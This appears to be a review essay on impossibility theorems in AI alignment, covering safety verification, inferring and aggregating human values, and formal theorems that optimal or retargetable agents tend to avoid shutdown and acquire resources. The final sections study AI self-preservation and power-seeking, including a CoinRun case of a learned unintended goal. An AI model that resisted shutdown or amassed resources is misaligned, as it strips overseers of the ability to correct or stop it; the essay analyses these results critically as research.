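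An agent is harder to check if it calls a language model repeatedly until the model signals that the task is finished, because that signal may never come. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter that forces the system into a final state. They also suggest a utility function with a time penalty that eventually exceeds any reward. The utility function would work only if the system maximised it, whereas the counter works whatever the system's goal is.

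They write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but guaranteed halting alone is not enough. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and does harm if T has finished by then. The program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input only if T never halts, so no algorithm can decide its safety for every T. Their neural-network example avoids the problem because its inputs have a fixed length. A class of systems that can always be checked this way needs limits on both running time and input size.

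Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned, and that checking it may take too long. Their filter can also be no more reliable than its judge, and they leave open how to write a judge that recognises harm.

### Do safe policies have measure zero?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility", two of which would still matter for systems that always halt. In the first, Yao claims that the parameter settings that make a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, robustly safe have measure zero. A network is robustly safe if every input is at least some distance ε from the point where the network's behaviour becomes harmful. Measure generalises length and volume. A single point on a line has measure zero, so a random draw from the line will almost certainly miss it.

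Yao starts from a safe setting of the parameters and argues that an arbitrarily small change can push the safety margin below ε. The argument fails if the margin is already larger than ε. Suppose a heater controller with one parameter, w, receives a signal x between 0 and 1 and outputs wx, and any output above 1 is harmful. Harm begins at x = 1/w, so if ε is 0.01, the controller is robustly safe for every w from 0 to about 0.99. These values form an interval with positive length, so they do not have measure zero. If w is 0.5, changing it to 0.51 leaves the controller safe.

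Yao also reports an experiment with 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, of which 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Such policies were rare, but if they had measure zero, the sample should have contained none. Yao nevertheless extends the measure-zero claim to every non-zero tolerance for error. Taken literally, that includes a tolerance of 100%, which every policy meets. A computer check of the core theorems, which Yao reports is in progress, should catch errors like these.

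Even from a correct theorem of this kind, we could infer little about training without a premise about how training chooses parameters. A marble rolling in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, although a randomly chosen spot would almost never be exactly there. Training also moves towards a target, so it may reach a set of parameters that a random choice would almost always miss. Yao assumes that typical training paths avoid very thin sets, which is most of what the argument needs to prove.

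Yao also calculates that only 1 in 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four bits is perfectly safe, but this assumes that exactly one function is safe. If safety requires only the answer "no" to one particular input, half the functions are safe.

### Verification that takes too long

Yao's other main claim is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, one can quickly confirm a "no" answer given the right evidence, here an input that causes harm. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and every known method for solving them takes exponentially long on some cases.

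The proof starts with a logical formula in m variables, each true or false. Yao constructs a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and harmfully on all others. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs, and deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete.

This argument is sound, and it removes one premise of the earlier results, because these policies are finite and always halt. It still requires one verifier to handle every policy, including those built from the hardest formulas. It also adds the premise that almost no error is allowed, since it covers only tolerances below 2^−m, which are too small to permit even one harmful input among all possible inputs.

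Yao argues that high-impact systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion. The hardness proof does not apply to error rates above 2^−m, where m is the input length in bits, so it covers one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits. A computer can check every input of that length, since there are at most about 537 million.

Random testing can show that an AI's errors are rare, though not that they never happen. If 299 randomly chosen inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, however many possible inputs there are. To be equally confident that it is below one in a billion, we would need about 3 billion passing tests. The test inputs have to resemble those in real use, and the method offers little protection against someone who searches for the rare harmful input.

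Yao similarly defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable, misaligned AI would look for edge cases. That is a good reason to want a guarantee that holds for every input, however contrived. But the coNP result is about the worst case over systems, not inputs. We could easily prove a guarantee covering every sensor reading for the delivery robot's program, even though other programs are very hard to check.

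### Finite hardware and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, using a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every logical sentence whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof represents a program's run as a finite grid of times and memory cells. A logical sentence can describe a complete run that halts, and some finite grid satisfies that sentence if and only if the program halts.

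Gumbau Mezquita, who accepts that exhaustive search can settle any fixed case, treats possible hardware configurations as finite structures and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. This adds the premise that a certificate must cover hardware of every finite size. The result still concerns a single algorithm that must handle every safety claim, and a particular claim about every size can be easy to prove. For example, programmers can prove that a sorting program works for lists of any length by showing that if it works for one length, it also works for the next.

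For fixed hardware, the argument relies on PSPACE-hardness. PSPACE contains problems that need only moderate memory but may take exponentially long to solve. This is another worst-case result, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that it does not make every safety specification hard to check.

The more original part models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes even one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its safety status will survive the next change. This result applies Rice's theorem to a new question. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

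That conclusion does not follow, as a simple counterexample shows. Suppose that a program is safe if it always gives a numerical answer and the answer is never 13, and that each modification adds 2 to every answer. A program that always answers 11 becomes unsafe after one modification, so the theorem applies to this kind of modification. But a program that always answers 0 will answer 2 after one modification, then 4, then 6, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet we can prove that it stays safe forever, because its answers are always even and 13 is odd. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but it does not rule out a proof about this one.

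Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers may escape the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of modifications, at the cost of some self-improvement.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that could fully check a general AI would itself be general, and so would need its own supervisor. This again assumes that the supervisor must be able to judge everything the other system might become. Another argument is that for any verifier that looks only at behaviour on a finite set of inputs, someone can build a system that passes every test and misbehaves elsewhere. That is correct, but verifiers can also examine the code, which is how we knew, without running any version of the number program, that it would never answer 13.

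### Guarantees for open-ended use

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is more cautious about verification than its title suggests. The paper cites hardness results for models closer to real AI systems. Checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method is very slow on some networks. For an idealised type of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, such checks are EXPSPACE-complete, so some cases need an exponential amount of memory. Großmann acknowledges that these worst-case results leave open whether restricted systems or particular properties are easy to verify.

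Großmann still considers worst-case analysis appropriate because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult situations. Like Yao's defence, this is a reason to protect one system against every situation, which does not require a method that can check every system. The argument also adds the premise that the guarantee must cover open-ended use in conditions nobody has fully described. Some researchers propose verifying an AI against a mathematical model of the world. Großmann replies that the guarantee would then depend on the model's accuracy, which is hard to ensure in a changing environment.

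Großmann is also right that a small error rate may not be good enough. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

The original theorem holds despite all these objections. No certifier can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will do harm, and a regulator or company that promised one would be promising the impossible. A real certifier has to leave some cases undecided, accept only systems built to be checked, or tolerate some mistakes.

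None of these theorems shows whether a broadly useful AI could belong to a class that people can check. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed it could not. Melo and colleagues have shown how to make such systems halt, but have not built a useful general AI with a proof that it is safe.

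## 2018 to 2025: proofs that human values cannot be inferred or combined

Melo and colleagues' filter needs a judge that recognises harm, and the off-switch game needs a robot with sensible beliefs about what people want. Both depend on some account of human values, which nobody can write out in full. Many researchers therefore hope that AI systems can infer each person's values from behaviour and then combine them across people, but there are impossibility theorems for both steps.

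### Preferences and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function from what the person does. Most assume that people choose the best option, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out how a person turns preferences into actions as well as what the preferences are.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, used a planner p to represent all of a person's rationality and biases. The planner takes a reward function R and produces a policy p(R). The observer knows the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

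Suppose that Maya always picks tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three splits fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Pick the higher reward |
| Perfectly irrational tea-hater | −1 | 0 | Pick the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Pick tea whatever the rewards |

A robot that wants to help Maya should buy more tea if she is a tea-lover and throw it away if she is a tea-hater. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her longer would not help. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

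### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would help here. They measured the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argued as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A program for the split therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, so no split can be much simpler than the policy itself.
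2. The three kinds of split in the table add very little to the policy. For example, the rational one gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy would do and 0 for anything else. These splits are therefore among the simplest possible.
3. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it receives, the behaviour stays the same. The true split therefore has a mirror image with opposite values and about the same complexity.

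The rational split is sensible for Maya's tea but absurd for her whole life, because it implies that she wanted every missed train and lost key.

The argument works only for programming languages that can express these operations briefly, since someone could design a language in which the true split had the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true split is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that an accurate account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The mirror image is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

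### Speech, error models and looking inside

The result depends on the premises that behaviour is the only data and simplicity is the only guide. Asking Maya what she likes does not by itself solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour, and a perfectly irrational tea-hater might say the opposite of what she feels. Her answer is useful only if we assume that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable but does not come from the data. People's reports about their own values also vary with details such as the order of the questions.

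Assumptions about human error help too. The most common is noisy rationality, the model from the off-switch game in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In its standard form, someone who values tea 1 unit more than coffee picks it about 73% of the time. If Maya picks tea every time, she probably likes it much more than coffee, and we can dismiss the tea-hater. But if she picks tea only because it is first on the menu, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will still conclude that she loves it. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modeled specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences.

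An observer might also look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She takes the same action in both cases, even though the rewards are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided we knew what its variables stood for.

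Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They see "no reason for despair", because there are many possible assumptions between noisy rationality, which is too strong, and simplicity, which is too weak. They hope a few modest ones would be enough to infer the rest from data. They also argue that people must already share such assumptions, since people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree. The theorem does not invalidate most practical methods, since these already assume something about human error. It does imply that behaviour can never show which of these assumptions is right, although it can refute some of them.

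### Arrow's theorem

Suppose we do know what each person prefers. Maya ranks tea above coffee above juice, Noor ranks coffee above juice above tea, and Oskar ranks juice above tea above coffee. Two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to juice, and two prefer juice to tea. Majority preferences can therefore form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the result for procedures that turn individual rankings into a collective one. If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all of these conditions:

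- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.

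Like von Neumann's proof, the theorem made people pessimistic about a whole line of research. Sen (1999) recalls in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that by the mid-1960s the economist William Baumol thought statements about the significance of welfare economics had "an ill-concealed resemblance to obituary notices".

### Sen and comparisons between people

Besides the five conditions, the theorem depends on what the procedure receives. Each person supplies a ranking and nothing else. Suppose that two offices must each choose tea or coffee for a shared pot, and that positive numbers show how strongly someone prefers tea:

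| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Second office | +1 | +1 | −50 | −48 |

In the second office, tea makes Cleo ill. The rankings are the same in both offices, so any procedure that uses only rankings must make the same choice in both.

Arrow deliberately left out this information. He wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which was the consensus among economists in the 1940s. He stated the premise openly, but it looked like scientific caution. Sen showed that Arrow's requirements together restrict the choice to procedures that resemble voting, so the theorem has little bearing on procedures that use richer information.

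Even rough comparisons between people remove the impossibility, but knowing how strongly each person feels on their own scale does not, because Cleo's 50 might describe the same feeling as Ana's 1. If we know only that Cleo would be worse off with tea than anyone would be with coffee, we can make coffee, the option whose worst-off person does best. Sen's example of a rough comparison is that we can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost.

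Grades offer another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If people grade each option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", we can rank the options by their median grade, which satisfies Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this possibility. But if people have very different standards for "good", grades may contain no more usable information than rankings, in which case a closely related impossibility result applies.

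Sen's way out requires deciding what to compare. If we compare happiness, we may overlook people who have learned to be content with very little. Sen prefers to compare people's capability to live well. That choice is a normative assumption too, so combining values raises the same difficulty as inferring them.

### Eckersley and incomplete rankings

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggested that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they might be able to compare people's preferences. He was more worried about theorems from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes that contain different people. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, derives a cycle from four plausible judgements. Suppose that a life at level 100 is excellent and that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living:

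1. Some population A, in which everyone is at 100, is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
2. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add many people at level 1. Everyone who already existed gains and the new lives are worth living, so the result is at least as good as A.
3. Replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone is at 2. If the second step added enough people, the greater equality makes the new population at least as good.
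4. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

The last three steps imply that the final population is better than A, but the first judgement implies that A is at least as good as the final population, so at least one judgement must be rejected.

Comparing people's welfare does not help here, because the theorem already assumes we know everyone's level of welfare. Eckersley instead questions the premise that an AI's objective must rank every pair of outcomes. In a partial order, some pairs are unranked, so the system treats neither outcome as better and does not treat the two as equal. He proved that at least two of the judgements in such a cycle must then be left open, because if only one were open, the other three would combine to settle it.

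A system could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement must have a probability of 25% or more. With n judgements, this minimum is 1/n.

A system with an incomplete ranking still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for supervision, pick at random or do nothing, though he admits that none of these is ideal. He also accepts that a system acting on probabilities will sometimes violate the judgements, though it will not systematically favour the same judgements. His proposal therefore makes the conflict visible without removing it. It also gives up completeness, an axiom that later became important in work on shutdown.

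Some philosophers prefer to reject one of the judgements, for example by accepting that population A could be worse than a large enough population of lives barely worth living. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into high-stakes systems while people disagree about it.

### Learning from a sample

Developers cannot ask everyone about everything. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models a procedure that uses only a random sample, in which each item records how one person ranks the possible outcomes of one issue. The procedure has to rank the outcomes of every issue, including those outside the sample.

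If every issue has two outcomes and the sample is large enough, choosing the set of answers that agrees with the most sampled opinions comes close to the best possible agreement with the whole population. The sample Qiu's bound requires grows with the flexibility of the system that learns from it. It also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes at least four times as much data.

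With three or more outcomes, and no restrictions on how the procedure may rank them, a version of Arrow's theorem returns. No procedure can satisfy all of these conditions with a probability that quickly approaches 1 as the sample grows:

- It does not go against a unanimous preference.
- Its order for two outcomes depends only on people's preferences between those two.
- It settles on one order for two outcomes whenever the population is not evenly split between them.

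There is no need to rule out dictators separately, because the procedure treats the people in its sample as interchangeable.

Qiu also studied cases in which some combinations of decisions are forbidden. A ranking of one outcome above another is "privileged" if switching to it never turns a permitted combination into a forbidden one. With stronger versions of the last two conditions, the impossibility holds if the privileged rankings for some issue form a loop through at least three outcomes. Suppose a jury must not recommend a harsher sentence for a small burglary than for a large one. For the small burglary, switching towards leniency never breaks the rule but switching towards severity can, so no loop forms.

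More data reduces sampling error but does not remove the impossibility, because each item in the sample is still only a ranking. The good result for two outcomes has a similar limit because it measures success by how many people agree, so Cleo's illness would count as one vote.

### What preference labels leave out

Brcic and Yampolskiy classify Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as an indistinguishability result and Arrow's as a trade-off. But Arrow's theorem also depends on lost information, because very different feelings can produce the same rankings. *Impossibility theorems in AI* quotes Richard Lipton's advice that anyone who has proved that no method of a certain type solves a problem should look carefully at methods outside that type. For both theorems, those are methods that use more information.

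Companies often train language models on very limited information. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model, ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

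The Borda rule escapes Arrow's theorem by violating independence. Suppose three of five annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so A ranks first. Now add a reworded copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, but B wins 7, so B ranks first although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This weakness matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer.

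Pooling labels also removes information about who disagrees. The standard method assumes noisy rationality, so someone who values A more than B by d chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If about 60% of the labels favour A, everyone may prefer it slightly, with d = 0.4. It is also possible that 70% of annotators choose A 85% of the time and the rest choose it only 1% of the time, in which case the average d is about −0.16, which favours B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves in general that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from such labels without information about the annotators. Developers can either collect some of that information or accept an approximate answer.

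Even a single person's choices can leave out how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves the style of two other answers, each worth 0.2. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far better. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the model its developer most prefers. An algorithm can do so if it has enough data on how much each improvement is worth.

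They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. Training on these amounts, rather than on choices alone, reduced the error in predicting new amounts by 56%. This suggests the amounts are more than noise, but the payments were hypothetical, so they may not show what people would really pay.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest making the annotators' amounts comparable by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. This stops wealthy annotators from dominating, but it also gives someone who cares deeply about the answers the same influence as someone who barely cares. Judging whether that is fair requires a way of comparing people that the amounts alone do not provide.

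## 2019 to 2023: theorems that optimal agents tend to seek power

If nobody can fully infer or combine people's values, AI systems may end up with goals that differ from what people want. The danger depends on what agents with such goals would do. Some researchers expect that agents with very different goals would all try to stay in operation and acquire resources, and since 2015 several of them have tried to prove it.

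### Omohundro's claim and a first model

Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal may still cause harm, because sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that agents might not pursue something even if it would help with their goals. For example, money would help most people with their goals, but few rob banks to get it.

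*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gave a mathematical model of a claim that had until then been purely philosophical. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among them and acts in each one, and more resources make more actions possible. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it always picks the best feasible strategy.

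Their example is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. There are two regions of four bits each, all set to 0, and the agent scores a point for every 1 in the second region and nothing for the first. If it leaves the first region alone, the best it can do is burn two bits of the second region to change the other two, which scores 2. If it burns all four bits of the first region, it can change all four bits of the second and score 4. Every optimal strategy therefore burns the whole first region.

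Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved this in general. If an agent is indifferent to a region whose resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little. In the example, it holds as long as the first region's state changes the agent's score by less than 2 points.

The proof relies on these premises:

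- The agent maximises utility exactly and knows what its actions will do.
- Utility adds up across regions, and regions affect each other only through resources.
- Some actions produce more resources than they use up.
- The agent stands outside the universe it acts on.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that their theorems were not difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already accepted Omohundro's argument. They used the theorems to answer critics who thought that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space contains far more resources than Earth. In the model, the agent leaves a region alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, however plentiful resources are elsewhere. The agent trades with people only while trade yields more than taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that powerful AI systems would by default have incentives to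 preserve themselves and amass resources. They acknowledged that exact maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, so the model may not predict which strategies a limited algorithm would find.

### Power as average attainable value

A theorem about an agent indifferent to people does not show how common such agents would be. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) instead examines which behaviour is optimal for most reward functions.

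The theorems are about finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in. That state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state, whatever happened earlier. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

A policy's discounted visit distribution records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot starts in a hall, moves to its charging dock and stays there, with γ = 0.9. The hall counts as 1 visit and the dock as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the hall has a reward of 2 and the dock a reward of 5, the policy is worth 2 × 1 + 5 × 9 = 47. The set of all visit distributions the robot could produce from a state represents its options there.

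Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take the best value that the agent could attain from a state under each reward function, and average this over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the value of the best policy and R(s) is the reward of the current state. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

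Suppose that every state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A robot that has been shut down can only stay in that state, so its power is the average of one reward, 1/2. A robot in a hall can enter any of three rooms and stay there, so its power is the average of the highest of three rewards, 3/4. With n rooms, its power is n/(n + 1).

This definition assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues therefore describe a variant that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find.

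### What "most" means

A robot's power also depends on the distribution of reward functions used in the average. If they all rewarded only the shutdown state, the robot would have the most power after shutdown. To avoid choosing one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the inequality as satisfy the reverse. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions.

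Suppose a robot must choose between shutting down and staying forever in one of three rooms, and the four outcomes have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The optimal choice is the outcome worth 3, which is shutdown in 6 of the 24 possible assignments. With n rooms and no ties, shutdown has the highest reward in n! of the (n + 1)! assignments, which is 1 in n + 1, or 0.1% if there are 999 rooms.

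The count would be the same even if the designers had deliberately assigned the 3 to shutdown. Their robot would shut down, but three quarters of the permutations of its reward function would still favour a room. "Tend" in the paper's title refers to this kind of proportion, not to how often real AI systems seek power.

### The two main theorems

One theorem is about keeping options open. Suppose the agent can choose action a or action b, and the visit distributions available after a include a relabelled copy of those available after b. Then a leads to at least as much power as b for most distributions of reward functions. If the agent can reach the states that follow a or b only by taking one of these actions, a is also at least as likely as b to be optimal for most distributions. Both results hold at every discount rate.

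The proof works by swapping rewards. If b is strictly better than a under some reward function, exchanging the rewards of the states after b with those of their copies after a gives a reward function for which a is strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the exchange, so at least as many permutations favour a as favour b.

One set of futures can contain a copy of another only if their timing matches. If b leads straight to a dock while a leads through a corridor to three docks, no relabelling works, because the corridor delays the robot by a step. The other theorem avoids this problem by considering agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Only the states they keep visiting affect that average. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and the two sets meet a condition about not sharing states with the remaining outcomes,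 most reward functions make ending up in the larger set at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the smaller one.

Shutdown counts as one lasting outcome because the agent can never leave it. If at least two other lasting outcomes are available, agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player about to meet a ghost can reach one lasting outcome, "game over", by moving towards the ghost and thousands by moving away. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

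The swapping argument alone guarantees only that at least half of the permutations do not favour the smaller set. Turner and colleagues suspected that a much larger set would produce a stronger tendency, but they left this as an open question. They also showed that an action can lead to more power and still usually not be optimal. In one example, a detour gives access to three lasting states, while the direct route leads to two of them. The power is 3/4 after the detour and 2/3 after the direct route, but the detour is best only if the third state has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time.

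Turner and colleagues' conclusion about shutdown needs all of these premises:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Rewards depend only on the state.
- The agent follows an exactly optimal policy.
- It maximises average reward over unlimited time.
- Shutdown is one state that the agent cannot leave, and other lasting states are available.
- Every permutation counts equally.

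The last premise is part of the definition of "most". Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that in practice designers may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

They said the results suggest that designers could not rely on deactivating a misbehaving agent, because agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they wrote that the theorems do not prove superintelligent AI will seek power, because real tasks are only partly observable and trained policies are rarely optimal.

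### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the premise that the agent is optimal. They noticed that the swapping argument works for any decision procedure whose choices change in the right way when the rewards change.

They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its parameters, such as its utility function, can always redirect it from the first set to the second. In their main example, the outcomes are shutdown, charging and delivering, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. One of the three agents they compare, a satisficer, picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

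| Utility of shutdown, charging, delivering | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Shutdown | Delivering | Shutdown or charging |
| 10, 0, 5 | Shutdown | Charging | Shutdown or delivering |
| 5, 10, 0 | Charging | Delivering | Shutdown or charging |
| 5, 0, 10 | Delivering | Charging | Shutdown or delivering |
| 0, 10, 5 | Charging | Shutdown | Charging or delivering |
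| 0, 5, 10 | Delivering | Shutdown | Charging or delivering |

The maximiser avoids shutdown in four of the six cases, and so does the minimiser, which always picks the worst outcome. The satisficer is never more likely to choose shutdown than to avoid it. Turner and Tadepalli proved similar results for agents that choose better options with higher probability, agents that pick the best of a few random options, and, more generally, any procedure that depends only on the options' expected utilities.

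Their main theorem also settles the question about larger sets. It has three conditions:

1. For every parameter setting that favours shutdown, there are n permutations that make the procedure favour something else.
2. The permuted settings all belong to the set of settings under consideration.
3. No two permutations ever produce the same setting.

Each setting that favours shutdown then comes with n settings of its own that favour the alternatives, so at most 1 in n + 1 settings favours shutdown.

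An agent that always takes the same action is not retargetable, because no change to its parameters changes what it does. It also matters whether rewards are assigned to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider a character in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that can take five actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If we permute rewards among the five actions, four out of five permutations favour an action other than climbing down, which leads to death. If we permute rewards among final outcomes, most permutations favour surviving. Their argument about power therefore needs a procedure that is retargetable over outcomes.

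To apply the theorem to machine learning, they treat training as the decision procedure, which takes a reward function and produces a policy, possibly with some randomness. The premise then requires that developers could redirect the policy to very different outcomes by changing the reward function. An older algorithm called DQN fails this test in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it explores so poorly that no reward for collecting items gets it out of the first room. A better algorithm might find both the key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If it trained a policy that stayed in the first room, the key must have been worth more than the sword, so swapping their values would produce a policy that gets the sword.

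Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that agents trained with sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will tend to seek power in the real world. They named three situations in which their results would not apply or would not be worrying: the AI shares people's interests, it is not retargetable at all, or it is retargetable only over actions.

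### Agents that have already been trained

Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and training favours some goals over others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to account for this by considering only the "training-compatible goal set", the set of reward functions for which everything the agent does in training is optimal.

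This set can contain goals that the developers did not intend. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour was compatible with a reward for reaching either the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead.

Krakovna and Kramar put a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutdown pays its reward only once here, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model the reward repeats forever. The proof has four steps:

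1. Take a compatible reward function for which shutdown is optimal in the new state.
2. Pick another new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and swap its reward with that of shutdown.
3. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by carrying on, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
4. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so the new reward function is still compatible.

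If n states can play this role, each gives a different reward function, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With ten such states, the bound is about 91%.

Step 3 needs a high discount factor (also called the discount rate, γ), because the discounted number of visits to the other state must be greater than 1. Suppose the robot needs ten steps to reach a room where it can stay. If γ is 0.8, the discounted visits add up to only 0.67. With a reward of 8 for shutdown and 7 for the room, shutdown is worth 8 and the room 4.7. After the swap, shutdown is still better, at 7 to 5.4. If γ is 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 3.9, so the swap always works.

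Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions that they would like others to relax or test:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects this goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

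The second assumption turns a count of goals into a probability. If ten compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown and one does not, the agent has a 91% chance of avoiding shutdown only when all eleven are equally likely. If training made the exception 20 times as likely as each of the others, that chance would be 33%.

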